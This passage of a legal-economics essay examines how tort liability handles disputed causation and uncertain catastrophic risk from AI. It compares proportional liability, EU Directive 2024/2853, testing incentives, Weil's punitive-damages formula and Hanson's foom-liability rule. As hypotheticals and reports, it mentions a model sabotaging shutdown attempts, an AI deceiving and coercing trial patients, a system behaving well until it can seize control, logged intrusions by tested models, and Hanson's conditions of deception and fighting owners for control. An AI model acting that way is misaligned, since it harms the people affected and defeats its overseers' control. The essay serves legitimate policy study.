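| 1.5 | 100 of 300 (33%) | $30 million | Nothing | $30 million |
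| 1.9 | 180 of 380 (47%) | $54 million | Nothing | $54 million |
| 2.5 | 300 of 500 (60%) | $90 million | $150 million | $90 million |

Under proportional liability, the company pays the right total in every row but the wrong amount to each patient. In the first row, each patient receives $100,000, which is a third of what each of the 100 victims lost and a windfall for the other 200.

The formula gives only a rough estimate. The epidemiologists Sander Greenland and James Robins showed in the 1980s that the chemical may have affected more people than the number of extra cases, because it can also cause disease years earlier in people who would eventually have developed it. The formula also uses a group average, which leaves out the claimant's own circumstances. A 2019 analysis of several glyphosate studies found a 41% higher rate of non-Hodgkin lymphoma in the most exposed groups, which the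 formula converts to a probability of only 29%. Hardeman could still win because his experts also considered how much Roundup he had used and which other causes they could exclude.

Courts have departed from the 50% rule in a few areas. In *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980), a woman whose mother had taken the drug DES during pregnancy could not identify the maker of the pills. California's Supreme Court allowed each maker to be held liable in proportion to its share of the market. In *Barker v Corus* (2006), the House of Lords made employers who had exposed a worker to asbestos liable for mesothelioma in proportion to the risk each had created. Parliament soon made each employer liable for the whole loss. As a result, in *Sienkiewicz v Greif* (2011), an employer had to pay in full although its asbestos had raised a woman's risk by only 18%, which implies a probability of about 15% that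 it caused her disease.

Nobody in these cases disputed general causation, i.e. that DES could injure daughters in the womb and that asbestos causes mesothelioma. The uncertainty was about which company or which fibres had caused the claimant's injury. The cases are therefore weak precedents for a claimant whose experts cannot convince their colleagues that the product does any harm.

### If the effect itself is in dispute

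Now suppose the experts also disagree about whether the chemical causes the disease, and the court thinks it 60% likely that it does. If it does, the chance that it caused a given claimant's disease is still a third, so the overall probability for each claimant is 60% of a third, or 20%. Proportional awards would fall from $100,000 to $60,000, and the company would pay $18 million in total. That amount cannot be right, because the company caused either $30 million of harm or none.

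Uncertainty about which 100 people the chemical harmed averages out over 300 claims, but uncertainty about whether it harms anyone does not, because all the claimants' experts are right or wrong together. If proportional liability covered both kinds of uncertainty, a company would have to pay something for every false alarm that a court took seriously. A court that saw a 10% chance that Bendectin caused birth defects would have made Merrell pay a little to each family whose child had the relevant defect. Merrell would have had almost as strong a reason to withdraw the drug as it had under the existing rule.

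The 50% rule has the opposite problem. If the court thinks the effect is only 40% likely, the company pays nothing, even though the expected harm is $12 million. The patients must then wait for better evidence, and the time limit for suing may run out first. A compromise is to require proof of general causation at the ordinary standard and then divide the damages in proportion. Each patient would receive $100,000 if the court thought the effect 60% likely, and nothing if it thought the effect 40% likely. This would limit payments for false alarms, but a small change in a judge's opinion could still decide whether the company pays $30 million.

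The outcome can also depend on how the court frames the questions. Suppose it is 60% likely that a chemical causes a disease, and that if it does, it triples the rate. The probability that it caused a particular claimant's disease is then two-thirds of 60%, or 40%. A jury that considers general and specific causation separately would find both more likely than not and award full damages, while one that considers only whether the chemical probably harmed this claimant would award nothing. American juries usually consider each element of a claim separately, which favours the claimant here.

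### The presumptions in Article 10

Article 10 of Directive 2024/2853, the European Union's new law on defective products, makes causation easier to prove. The claimant initially bears the burden of proof. But if the claimant shows that the product is defective and that the damage is of a kind typically consistent with that defect, the court must presume that the defect caused the damage. The court must also presume that a product is defective if it malfunctioned obviously in normal use, if it did not meet mandatory safety requirements meant to prevent that damage, or if the maker failed to disclose evidence a court had ordered it to produce.

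Article 10(4) requires a court to presume a defect, a causal link or both if the claimant meets two conditions. First, proving the point must be excessively difficult despite any disclosure of evidence, in particular because of technical or scientific complexity. The Directive's preamble gives as examples the link between a medicine and a later illness, and a link that the claimant could prove only by explaining the inner workings of an AI system. The claimant must give reasons why the proof is difficult but does not have to prove the difficulty. Second, the claimant must show that the defect or causal link is "likely". The maker can rebut any of these presumptions.

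The Directive does not require expert consensus, but it does not define "likely". German judges ordinarily have to be convinced of a fact, so a likely link would presumably be easier to show. In Ireland, where the ordinary standard is already the balance of probabilities, the presumption might add very little. It would not help the 300 patients in either country, because the chance that the chemical harmed any given one of them is only one in three, and disclosure would not change that.

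European courts already had some freedom to find causation before scientists agreed. In *W and Others v Sanofi Pasteur* (2017), a healthy man developed multiple sclerosis soon after a hepatitis B vaccination. Medical research had neither established nor ruled out a link. The Court of Justice held that national judges could still infer causation from serious, specific and consistent evidence, such as the short interval and the absence of the disease in his family. They could not treat such facts as automatic proof. The decision is humane, but its reasoning is vulnerable to the Bendectin problem, because when millions of people receive a vaccine, some will fall ill the next month by coincidence.

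### Which AI harms raise a causation dispute

| Harm | Can an AI system cause it? | Did it cause this injury? |
|---|---|---|
| An agent breaks into a company's computers | Not in dispute | Usually clear if there are logs |
| A criminal uses a model to steal from a bank account | Not in dispute | The victim may never learn that a model was involved |
| A terrorist releases a virus after getting laboratory advice from a model | Experts disagree about how much models help | Depends on whether the terrorist would have succeeded without the model |
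| A user becomes depressed or dies by suicide after long conversations with a chatbot | Experts may disagree, especially about the size of the effect | The conversations are on record, but the person may have had other reasons |

Psychological injury will likely produce the hardest disputes in the near future. Besides the Garcia and Raine cases, Ramakrishnan lists newer suits against Character.AI and OpenAI, including *Montoya* and *Shamblin*, both filed in late 2025. In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. With about 800 million weekly users, that is more than a million people. Some of them would die by suicide whatever the chatbot wrote, and distress may be what leads some people to use a chatbot. A higher suicide rate among heavy users would therefore prove little about general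 causation.

Researchers could learn more by comparing users before and after a company changed its model, because a change that reaches everyone on the same day does not depend on how each user was feeling. The companies hold most of the data such a study would need.

Families suing over a chatbot have better evidence of specific causation than Hardeman had. Nobody recorded what glyphosate did inside his body, but a chat log can show that a chatbot discouraged a teenager from talking to his parents or described a method of suicide. If chatbots raised the suicide rate of heavy users by half, the statistics alone would imply a 33% probability that a chatbot caused a given heavy user's suicide. A chat log like that could raise the probability well above 50%. An expert would still have to give the jury reasons to believe that the teenager would otherwise have lived. In the European Union, the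 new Directive covers psychological injury only if it is medically recognised, so ordinary distress would not be enough.

Experts on AI behaviour may also have trouble with the American rules for admitting expert evidence. Their methods are only a few years old, which is a disadvantage under *Frye*. Under *Daubert*, a defendant could ask for the error rate of a test whose results change with the judging rules, as in the experiment by Gupta and colleagues. This matters most when the claimant needs the test to prove what a model can cause, and less if the model has already done it in public.

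A logged intrusion raises few of these problems. OpenAI itself said that its models had compromised Hugging Face's systems, so both general and specific causation can be shown without epidemiological evidence. But in a negligence claim, the claimant must also show that the missing precaution would have prevented the harm. Logs may settle this if the precaution was simply to disconnect the test from the internet, but not if the claimant says that different training would have prevented the intrusion, because researchers disagree about which training methods work. Under strict liability, the claimant would not have to prove that a precaution would have worked.

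## Who tests for the risk and who has to disclose it

When experts disagree about a product's dangers, the company that sells it often has the evidence they need or is the only one able to produce it. School districts suing Meta say in court filings that in 2020 its researchers had people stop using Facebook for a week, and that these people then reported less depression, anxiety and loneliness. An experiment like this can help separate cause from effect, which surveys alone can't do. According to the filings, Meta ended the project without publishing the results. Meta says the method was flawed.

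Whether a company runs such a study, and whether anyone else sees the result, depends partly on how the study would affect the company's legal position. The liability rule therefore partly determines whether experts reach consensus. If the rule discourages the research needed for consensus, courts that wait for it may wait a very long time.

### What a company gains by finding out

Steven Shavell's *Liability and the Incentive to Obtain Information about Risk* (1992) compares how strict liability and negligence affect a company's incentive to learn about a risk before it acts. According to Bajtelsmit and Thistle's *Liability, Insurance and the Incentive to Obtain Information About Risk* (2014), Shavell found that strict liability leads to the right amount of investigation, while the result under negligence depends on the details of the rule.

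Suppose a company thinks there is a 10% chance that its new model has a flaw that would cause $100 million of damage. A $20 million safeguard would prevent all of the damage, and a $1 million test would show whether the flaw exists. Without the test, the expected damage is $10 million, so the safeguard isn't worth installing. With the test, the company spends $1 million and has a 10% chance of needing the safeguard, for an expected cost of $3 million. Testing therefore saves $7 million on average.

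| Rule | Company's expected cost without the test | With the test | Does it test? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict liability | $10 million | $3 million | Yes |
| Negligence, judged only on what the company knew | Nothing | $3 million | No |
| Negligence, if failing to test is itself careless | $10 million | $3 million | Yes |
| Negligence, judged on what everyone knows by the trial | $10 million | $3 million | Yes |

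Strict liability works here because the company's costs are the same as society's. If a court considers only what the company knew, releasing an untested model without the safeguard looks reasonable, so the company can avoid liability by not testing. Courts can prevent this by asking whether the company should have tested, but they then need to estimate how much the test was worth before its result was known. In this example, the test was worth running only if the chance of a flaw was above 1.25%, so an expert who puts the chance at 1% and another who puts it at 10% would disagree about whether the company was careless. Under strict liability, the court doesn't have to answer that question, but a company that believes the 1% figure still won't test.

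Louis Kaplow and Shavell argued in 1992 that negligence can also give companies too much incentive to investigate, because a company that meets the standard of care pays nothing for the remaining harm. Suppose the safeguard prevents only $60 million of the $100 million. The test is then worth at most $4 million to society. Under the hindsight version of negligence in the table, it is worth up to $8 million to the company, which escapes liability for the other $40 million by installing the safeguard. Too much testing is probably not the main worry with frontier AI, since other developers can also learn about risks from one developer's results.

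Shavell's comparison leaves out insurance, which can make ignorance more attractive. A company that doesn't know whether its product is dangerous can buy insurance at a price based on the average risk. If it investigates first, it may learn that it faces much higher costs. Bajtelsmit and Thistle show that under either strict liability or negligence, a risk-averse company may then refuse even free information.

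### Hindsight before and after the sale

American courts sometimes judge a product's design using information that emerged only after years of use, as in some asbestos cases. Omri Ben-Shahar's 1998 article *Should Products Liability Be Based on Hindsight?* examined how this affects manufacturers' incentives. Judging designs by hindsight gives a company a reason to look for dangers before the sale, as in the last row of the table.

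That works only if a test could have found the danger. If no such test existed, the company in the example could either install the safeguard for $20 million without knowing whether it was needed, or release the model and expect to pay $10 million. It would release the model, and hindsight liability would compensate the victims without producing any knowledge or preventing any harm. A larger expected loss might persuade the company to install the safeguard or cancel the model, but no one would learn whether the flaw was there.

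After the sale, the incentive to investigate can reverse. In a separate paper on product recalls, Ben-Shahar found that existing products liability law weakens manufacturers' incentive to learn about products already in use, and that heavier liability after a recall can make them leave a product on the market longer. Suppose a product has caused $50 million of injuries that nobody has traced to it, and will cause another $50 million if it stays on sale. If the maker announces the danger and withdraws the product, the people already injured will sue for $50 million. If it keeps quiet, and there is a 30% chance that someone else discovers the link and it has to pay for all $100 million of injuries, its expected liability is $30 million.

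Punitive damages can make it much more expensive for a maker to stay silent about a danger, because courts may award them if the maker knew of it. But they also give a maker that only suspects a problem a reason not to investigate. Choosing not to investigate doesn't fully protect the maker, since American courts can also award punitive damages for reckless indifference. Still, a claimant would find it easier to prove that the company had read a damning report than that it had avoided commissioning one.

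### When test results become evidence

Ramakrishnan thinks AI developers may have especially weak incentives to test for risks. Companies already have commercial reasons not to look for faults that would embarrass them. Lawsuits add to these, because a test record can help a claimant prove that the model caused the injury and that the developer knew it might. Proof of that knowledge can expose the developer to punitive damages. Makers of cars, chemicals and consumer goods face similar lawsuits, but regulators can require them to test or disclose. Ramakrishnan sees no comparable regime for AI developers, so he expects a purely self-interested AI developer to have less reason to test than those companies do.

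The glyphosate litigation shows how a company's own inquiries can give claimants evidence against it. Claimants used a 1999 report by Monsanto's consultant James Parry to argue that the company had known of a possible problem. About half of the final award in *Johnson* was punitive.

Testing also helps a defendant, because it is evidence of care. In its answer to the lawsuit by Adam Raine's family, OpenAI relied on its tests and on a safety scorecard it had published. Ramakrishnan adds that under negligence, a company's lawyers can tell its managers that good testing may save the company from a ruinous judgment. Under strict liability, they can't promise that testing will excuse the company if the harm happens anyway.

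Which effect is stronger probably depends on what the company finds and what it does next. A clean result helps its defence, and finding and fixing a fault usually does too. The worst case for the company is finding a serious fault and leaving it alone. Developers therefore have the least legal reason to look for faults they don't know how to fix. In frontier AI, those may be the faults researchers most need to hear about. If a developer finds that its model sometimes sabotages attempts to shut it down, and nobody understands why, publishing the result would help the field but leave the developer with a known danger and no proven remedy.

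The same incentives can affect the choice of test. A narrow test that the model is likely to pass gives the company favourable evidence to show a jury, while an open-ended search for bad behaviour may produce evidence against the company. Counting a developer's tests would miss this difference.

### Why strict liability is only a partial cure

If knowledge of a danger makes a company look careless, one response is strict liability, which holds the company liable whether or not it was careless. Ramakrishnan accepts that this might reduce the problem but gives several reasons why it wouldn't remove it. Juries could still award punitive damages, and larger sums for pain and suffering, against a company that had behaved badly. A legislature could abolish both, but compensation alone may not be enough to make companies careful.

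His more important reason concerns causation. Strict liability made the $1 million test worthwhile in the earlier example because the company expected to pay for all the damage. Suppose instead that victims of an untested model could prove what had injured them only one time in five. The company would then expect to pay $2 million if it didn't test and $3 million if it did, so it would not test. Strict liability makes testing worthwhile here only if victims would succeed more than 30% of the time. Wendy Wagner similarly argued in *Choosing Ignorance* (1997) that a manufacturer of toxic chemicals that does no research can generally avoid liability.

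Ramakrishnan argues that strict liability makes evidence of causation even more damaging to the company. A company that took care can admit that its product caused an injury and still win a negligence case. It would usually lose a strict liability case by admitting this, so strict liability gives it more reason to avoid creating the evidence.

Ramakrishnan gives the example of releasing a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. If a developer keeps the weights on its own servers, it can log what users do, and the logs may show that a criminal used the model in a cyberattack. If it publishes the weights, the victims may never be able to prove which model the criminal used. The requirement to prove causation therefore gives developers a reason to choose the riskier release. Under negligence, they also have a reason not to, because a jury might find the release careless.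 Ramakrishnan sees no similar counterweight under strict liability.

That counterweight is weaker than it appears, because a victim who can't identify the model can't sue its developer for negligence either. It matters more when there is some evidence of which model the attacker used, but only weak evidence. Judges are sometimes lenient about causation when the defendant was clearly careless. In *Zuchowicz v. United States* (1998), Judge Guido Calabresi held that if an act is careless because it makes a certain kind of accident more likely, and that kind of accident then happens, this can be enough to find that the act caused it.

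Shavell and Ramakrishnan disagree less than they seem to, because Shavell's result depends on companies expecting to pay for the harm they do, while Ramakrishnan describes cases where poor evidence lets companies avoid paying. Strict liability should therefore encourage testing most for harms that are easy to trace, such as a logged break-in, and least for those that are hard to trace, such as a subtle effect on users' mental health.

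### Liability for failing to test

Courts can discourage defendants from staying ignorant of risks by making them disprove causation. In *Haft v. Lone Palm Hotel* (1970), a father and his young son drowned in a California hotel pool that had no lifeguard, and nobody saw what happened. The state's Supreme Court made the hotel prove that its carelessness hadn't caused the deaths, partly because a lifeguard would have been a witness. A court could treat a developer that carelessly kept no logs the same way. *Haft* is less helpful when experts dispute whether a product can cause the injury at all, because everyone already knew that people can drown in pools.

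The evidence scholar Margaret Berger proposed a more radical change in *Eliminating General Causation* (1997). A claimant would have to show that a company had carelessly failed to research its product's risks or to share what it found, but not that the product could cause the claimant's disease. The company could then no longer benefit from the gap in knowledge it had left. Wagner also wanted to free claimants from having to prove causation in toxic chemical cases.

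Bendectin illustrates a problem with Berger's rule. Among a million babies whose mothers took a harmless drug, about 30,000 would still have a birth defect. If the maker had neglected its research, the rule could make it liable to all those families, although it had harmed none of them. The threat would be a very strong incentive to test, but the amount at stake would depend on how common the disease was rather than on how dangerous the drug was. A court would also have to decide how much research was enough, and experts can disagree about that.

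Berger and Aaron Twerski later proposed a narrower rule for medicines, under which a patient who couldn't prove that a drug had injured her could recover damages because the company's failure to disclose the risk had deprived her of an informed choice. David Bernstein (2005) criticised the proposal, which they had based on the Bendectin litigation, in *Learning the Wrong Lessons from "An American Tragedy"*. It is hard to decide which uncertain risks would have mattered to a patient, and companies might respond by warning about everything. The rule might help a chatbot user who would have stopped using the product after reading its test results, but it wouldn't help a stranger whose computers an AI agent attacked, because the stranger never chose to use the product.

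### Ordering the missing research

In *The Knowledge Remedy* (2020), Alexandra Lahav proposed that courts order a company to pay for the missing studies when it had failed in its duty to investigate but the claimants could not yet prove that its product had harmed them. The company would not have to pay for injuries that its product may not have caused, and the studies would produce evidence that other scientists could use.

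People living near a DuPont plant in West Virginia had been drinking water contaminated with PFOA, a chemical used to make non-stick coatings. Under a 2005 settlement, the residents and DuPont chose three epidemiologists and agreed to accept their conclusions on general causation, meaning whether PFOA could cause particular diseases. About 69,000 people gave health information and blood samples. By 2012 the panel had found a probable link with six diseases, including kidney and testicular cancer, and no probable link with many others. After that, DuPont could no longer dispute that PFOA could cause the six diseases, and residents gave up claims about the others. In 2017 DuPont and a company it had spun off agreed to pay about $671 million to settle some 3,500 cases.

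The panel needed seven years, which is too long for some sick people and for most AI models. By the time a similar panel reported on a chatbot, the developer would probably have replaced it several times. A court could order the developer to preserve the old model and its logs, but researchers would still have to show that their findings applied to the new one. American claimants' lawyers might also be reluctant to bring these cases, since they are usually paid a share of the damages and an order for research provides none.

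The remedy would suit some AI disputes better than others. A court could order a before-and-after comparison of chatbot users, for example, because the developer already has the data. No panel could observe enough large disasters to measure how often frontier models cause them. A panel could look for behaviour that might lead to a disaster, but experts would still disagree about how often it would.

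### Records that a company must keep

In *Catastrophic Liability*, Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025) argue that frontier developers should document their safety work throughout development, including how they weighed risks and why they accepted them. They believe this can help the companies as well as the public, because a responsible developer could prove that it took care. One model they cite is aviation, where software makers must document their work so that authorities can audit it. They also argue that American courts would already give voluntary documentation standards some weight in negligence cases.

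Kierans and colleagues cite research by Decker and Rauhut, who worked with judges, lawyers and insurers and concluded that good records of how a nuclear operator is governed can significantly reduce its exposure to liability. Ramakrishnan warns of almost the opposite, that a careful record gives claimants' lawyers more to attack. Nuclear operators, however, also have inspectors who can require records and act on them. For AI developers, a written explanation of why the company accepted a risk may be the document that most angers a jury. In an experiment that the economist W. Kip Viscusi published in 2000, mock jurors tended to punish companies more heavily if the companies had formally weighed the cost of a safety measure against the lives it would save, which is roughly the calculation the Hand formula requires.

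A documentation duty might still help if it applied to every developer, because no company could then gain by keeping fewer records. It would be much weaker if developers could choose what to investigate. Kierans and colleagues describe how Japan's nuclear industry before the Fukushima disaster followed formal procedures while practising "strategic overlooking" of uncomfortable knowledge. A developer could similarly file complete records of every test it ran but never run the tests that might reveal a danger. To prevent that, someone outside the company has to specify or run some of the tests, which is a matter for audits and reporting laws.

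### What Article 9 makes a company disclose

Under Article 9 of Directive 2024/2853, a person who sues over a defective product in the European Union can obtain relevant evidence from the defendant after presenting enough facts to make the claim plausible. The defendant has to disclose only what is necessary and proportionate. Courts must protect trade secrets, but they can require a company to present technical evidence in a form that people can understand. According to the preamble, a company may also have to create a new document by compiling evidence it already has. If a company refuses to disclose evidence, its product is presumed to have been defective.

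Article 9's disclosure duty should help a chatbot user's family see the developer's mental health tests, but it covers only existing evidence, so it does nothing about tests the developer never ran. Without a separate duty to test, Article 9 could even make developers slightly less willing to test, since a European claimant could now obtain a damaging report that might previously have stayed in the company's files. The courts' power to keep evidence confidential is reasonable for trade secrets, but it can also prevent outside researchers from ever seeing a study that was shown to a judge.

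Only individuals can claim under the Directive, so the hospital attacked by a computer worm could not use Article 9. Negligence claims generally depend on national disclosure rules. The European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive that would have let courts order disclosure about high-risk AI systems in negligence-type claims, but abandoned it in early 2025.

American claimants can usually demand a wider range of documents before trial. Ramakrishnan cites research which found that lawyers' private investigations had helped to start some car recalls. But judges can seal documents, and a settlement can end a case before the public sees much. Megan Garcia's case was settled, so no jury heard a full account of how the companies had tested the chatbot.

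### Whether lawsuits have changed AI testing

No study seems to show that lawsuits in 2025 or 2026 changed what AI developers test or publish. The best circumstantial evidence concerns mental health. Raine's parents sued OpenAI in August 2025. In October the company published its estimate of how many users showed signs of suicidal planning or intent. It also said it would add emotional reliance and mental health emergencies other than suicide to its standard tests for new models.

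The timing is consistent with the lawsuit having influenced OpenAI's decision to publish, but any one of several other pressures might have been enough. Newspapers were covering the same deaths, the Federal Trade Commission had demanded information from chatbot companies in September, and California had just passed a law on companion chatbots. OpenAI's publication still shows that a company facing such a suit may disclose the risk.

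The July 2026 disclosures also went against the incentive Ramakrishnan describes. OpenAI may have had little choice but to admit its part in the break-in at Hugging Face, since Hugging Face could have gone public anyway. Anthropic's disclosure is stronger evidence, because the company searched its own tests for breaches. Neither company appears to have been responding to a lawsuit. Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology sued OpenAI about a month after the company published its findings on the break-in, and a developer's lawyers could now cite the suit as a reason to publish less.

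## Damages and insurance when the probability of disaster is disputed

A company may test its model thoroughly, publish everything it finds, and still take too large a risk, because the worst outcome would cost far more than the company could pay. Lawyers call a company that cannot pay full damages judgment-proof, and the threat of damages deters such a company less than it should. Some possible AI disasters are also uninsurable, meaning that the loss would be too large for any company or insurer to pay, or that no court would be left to award damages.

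A court can order compensation for an ordinary accident without knowing how likely the accident was. But no lawsuit could make a developer pay in full for an uninsurable disaster, so charging the developer for that risk requires estimating its probability beforehand. Experts' estimates can differ by a factor of a hundred or more.

### Why damages deter less near insolvency

Ramakrishnan imagines a developer that owns less than $1 trillion and can release a model in two ways. One carries a 1% risk of $1 trillion in property damage, while the other carries a 1% risk of $5 trillion in damage but is considerably more profitable. Under strict liability, either disaster would cost the developer everything it owns, so it has no reason to choose the safer release.

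He argues that negligence works better here. A developer that chose the safer release might persuade a jury that it had taken reasonable care, and would then owe nothing. Suppose the developer owns $900 billion and the safer release would raise its chance of winning in court by 20 percentage points. A 1% risk of losing $900 billion is an expected loss of $9 billion, so the better odds are worth 20% of that, or $1.8 billion. The developer would choose the safer release unless the other one earned at least $1.8 billion more.

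A negligence rule has a smaller advantage when the company is poorer. In Ramakrishnan's example of three safety programmes that reduce the risk of a $200 billion loss, the developer owns only $5 billion.

| Programme | Cost of the programme | Chance of disaster | Expected loss of the company's assets | Total under strict liability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing | 2% | $100 million | $100 million |
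| Basic | $10 million | 1% | $50 million | $60 million |
| Advanced | $50 million | 0.5% | $25 million | $75 million |
| Comprehensive | $200 million | 0.1% | $5 million | $205 million |

Under strict liability, the developer stops at the basic programme, although the comprehensive one would be best for society. Under negligence, if the court accepts the advanced programme as reasonable care, the developer can spend $50 million and owe nothing, which is cheaper than $60 million. But if the court requires the comprehensive programme, the developer does better by keeping the basic one and risking bankruptcy.

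Ramakrishnan thinks negligence gives a significant incentive to adopt both of the better programmes, but on his own figures it would make the comprehensive one worthwhile only for a company with more than about $30 billion. Strict liability would do so only for a company with more than about $37.5 billion. Like Teitelbaum's result on ambiguous risks, his argument depends on the company being able to predict the court's standard of care.

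### Charging for the disaster that did not happen

Weil would keep strict liability but change the damages. In *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk* (2024), he proposes that when an AI system causes a harm small enough for the company to pay for, courts award punitive damages that reflect the uninsurable risk the company took with the same system.

His example is an AI system that runs a clinical trial for a risky drug. It cannot recruit enough patients honestly, so it deceives and coerces people into taking part, and some of them fall ill and sue. The developer presumably thought the system was safe to use. Luckily, its faults appeared in a clinical trial and not in something much worse.

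In the AXRP podcast episode *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil*, Weil imagines a system that has a 0.01% chance of causing a million deaths and a 0.0001% chance of causing human extinction. With eight billion people alive, the expected deaths are 100 and 8,000. At the interviewer's rough figure of $10 million per life, the expected losses are $1 billion and $80 billion. Extinction is the less likely outcome, but it accounts for nearly all of the total and is the one experts disagree about most.

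Weil (2024), in *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages*, gives a formula for the punitive award in a single case:

S = N × (CP ÷ CT) × (EP ÷ EA)

S is the award. N is the expected uninsurable harm, which is the size of each possible disaster multiplied by its probability when the company trained or released the system. CP is the claimant's own loss, and CT is the total compensable harm the system was expected to cause. The elasticities EP and EA measure how much precautions against the smaller harms would also reduce the uninsurable risk. EP is the elasticity for this claimant's injury, and EA is the average.

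Suppose a model has a 1% chance of causing a $100 million harm and some chance of causing a $1 trillion disaster, which one expert puts at 0.01% and another at 1%. If the model can cause only one kind of smaller harm, the elasticities EP and EA are equal and cancel out.

| | Disaster at 0.01% | Disaster at 1% |
|---|---|---|
| Expected uninsurable harm, N | $100 million | $10 billion |
| Award if CT is the harm expected in advance ($1 million) | $10 billion | $1 trillion |
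| Award if CT is the harm actually done ($100 million) | $100 million | $10 billion |

The second row fits the purpose of the proposal. A court can order the award only if the smaller accident happens, which has a 1% chance, so the award has to be 100 times N for the developer to pay N on average.

The third row follows from another passage in the same essay, where Weil says that estimating CT means estimating how much compensable harm the system has actually done. On that reading, the developer would expect to pay only a hundredth of N. The two readings agree if the smaller harms are almost certain to occur, which Weil may have assumed.

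### What the elasticities do

Elasticity is 1 if a precaution that halves the smaller harm also halves the uninsurable risk, and 0.2 if it reduces that risk by only 10%.

Suppose a developer expects its system to cause $50 million of harm by deceiving people, with an elasticity of 1, and $50 million by miscalculating invoices, with an elasticity of 0.2. The average elasticity is 0.6. If N is $100 million and both harms happen as expected, the deceived people receive about $83 million in punitive damages and the customers with wrong invoices receive about $17 million. The developer therefore has more reason to prevent deception, which is more closely related to the disaster.

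But the formula uses elasticity only to divide the total among cases. If every smaller harm had an elasticity of 0.01, precautions against those harms would hardly reduce the risk of disaster, yet EP ÷ EA would still average 1 and the developer would still owe all of N. In reply to a comment on his essay, Weil said that punitive damages should be available only to the extent that precautions against the smaller harm also reduce the larger one. The formula would need another term to impose that limit.

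A developer could still lower the award by reducing N directly, provided the jury could tell that N had fallen. Weil suggests using model evaluations to estimate, for each route to disaster, whether the system could take that route and whether it would. The sum over the known routes would be a minimum for N, since there may be others. Experts already disagree about what such evaluations measure, so both sides could probably find a reputable expert to testify for them.

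### The limits on punitive damages

American courts can currently award punitive damages only for malicious or reckless conduct. A developer that was careless, or strictly liable without fault, would not have to pay them. Weil does not think judges could relax this requirement for AI alone, so he considers legislation the more likely route. Legislators could also announce the rule before the first accident, whereas a court has to wait for a case.

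The constitutional guarantee of due process limits the size of punitive awards, and even a legislature must respect that limit. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), an insurer had refused to settle claims against a driver over a fatal accident, exposing him to a judgment far above his policy limit. Utah's courts allowed him and his wife $1 million in compensation and $145 million in punitive damages. The US Supreme Court reversed the punitive award. It declined to set a fixed limit but wrote that few awards much above a single-digit multiple of the compensation would satisfy due process.

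In *Philip Morris v. Williams* (2007), the U.S. Supreme Court held that a jury may not punish a company for injuring people outside the lawsuit, though it may consider the danger to them when deciding how badly the company behaved. A smoker's widow had won $821,000 in compensation and $79.5 million in punitive damages. Oregon's Supreme Court later upheld the punitive award on a separate procedural ground.

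For a $100 million harm, nine times the compensation is $900 million. The award would have to be a hundred times the compensation on the sceptical expert's estimate and ten thousand times on the pessimist's. The smallest figure in the table, $100 million, would probably fall within the limit on size, but it would deter least.

Weil says there is no precedent for basing punitive damages on risks that never materialised. *TXO Production v. Alliance Resources* (1993) comes fairly close. The Supreme Court upheld $10 million in punitive damages on $19,000 of actual loss, partly because the defendant's scheme to avoid paying royalties could have cost the other company millions. In *Philip Morris*, however, the Court explained that the potential harm it had considered in *TXO* was harm to the claimant, whereas almost all the victims of a $1 trillion disaster would be other people.

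Weil's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* also suggests paying part of the punitive awards into a safety fund, so that one injured patient would not collect billions of dollars for a disaster that never happened. But the fund would not obviously make the award constitutional, since the defendant would still pay the same amount.

### When the smaller accident never comes

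The proposal depends on a smaller accident happening first. Weil accepts that it would not work well if such accidents were rare, or if AI company leaders expected them to be rare. If an AI system behaved perfectly until it could seize control, nobody would have a reason to sue before then.

The problem begins well before that extreme, because the award must rise as the smaller accident becomes rarer, and eventually the company cannot pay it. Suppose a developer can pay at most $50 billion. If N is $100 million, as the sceptic estimates, the developer can pay the full award only if the smaller accident has at least a 0.2% chance of happening. If N is $10 billion, as the pessimist estimates, that minimum rises to 20%. The proposal therefore becomes less workable as the expected harm from a disaster increases.

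Weil also acknowledges that the threat of large awards could lead companies to eliminate the warning accidents without doing much to prevent the disaster. A developer might train its agent never to deceive patients in a trial without finding out why it had deceived them. He relies on elasticity to prevent this, so the missing term in the formula matters.

### Managers and juries who believe different experts

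A company's disbelief in the danger matters less under this scheme than under ordinary liability. If its managers believe the 0.01% estimate but expect juries to believe the 1% estimate, they still have a reason to be careful. The scheme fails if they also doubt that the smaller accident will happen, or expect every jury to agree with them. Trout (2024) argues in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* that the developers who most underestimate the risks are likely to be the most successful, since they move fastest and spend least on caution.

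Weil expects each side's expert to give a different probability at trial and the jury to choose between them. He is not very worried about mistakes, because deterrence depends on what developers expect to pay on average, so juries need only avoid being systematically wrong in one direction. But when the two estimates are a hundred times apart, errors do not reliably cancel out. If half of all juries awarded $10 billion and half awarded $1 trillion, the average would be $505 billion, which is about fifty times too much if the sceptic is right and about half the correct amount if the pessimist is right.

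Experiments with mock juries give more reason for doubt. *Punitive Damages* (2002), by Cass Sunstein, W. Kip Viscusi and three colleagues, describes about twenty of them. Participants largely agreed about how badly a company had behaved, but the sums they awarded were erratic, and deliberation made the awards larger and more variable. Jurors in an AI case would also have to weigh a disputed probability.

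*Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (Trout, 2024) concludes that the damages awards would send developers a very noisy signal, and that developers might find good lawyers a safer investment than safety research.

### Hanson's eight conditions

*Foom Liability* (Hanson 2023) proposes a way to increase damages without asking a jury to estimate the probability of disaster. Robin Hanson, an economist, was responding to the fear that an AI system might improve itself extremely fast, change its values without its owners noticing, and kill everyone. He is less worried about this than many others are, but he wanted a policy that would help if they were right without being a large burden if they were wrong. Because the feared sequence of events is so specific, he expects many near misses for every disaster.

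Under his rule, developers would be strictly liable for certain harms, and the damages would be:

D = (M + H) × F^N

H is the victims' loss. M is a fixed sum, which makes a near miss expensive even if it hurts hardly anyone. F is a number greater than 1, and N (unrelated to Weil's N) is how many of eight conditions contributed to the harm:

- the system was improving itself
- it acted as an agent
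- it could do a wide range of tasks
- it deceived people intentionally
- its owners monitored it negligently
- its values changed greatly
- it fought its owners for control of itself
- it stole other people's property

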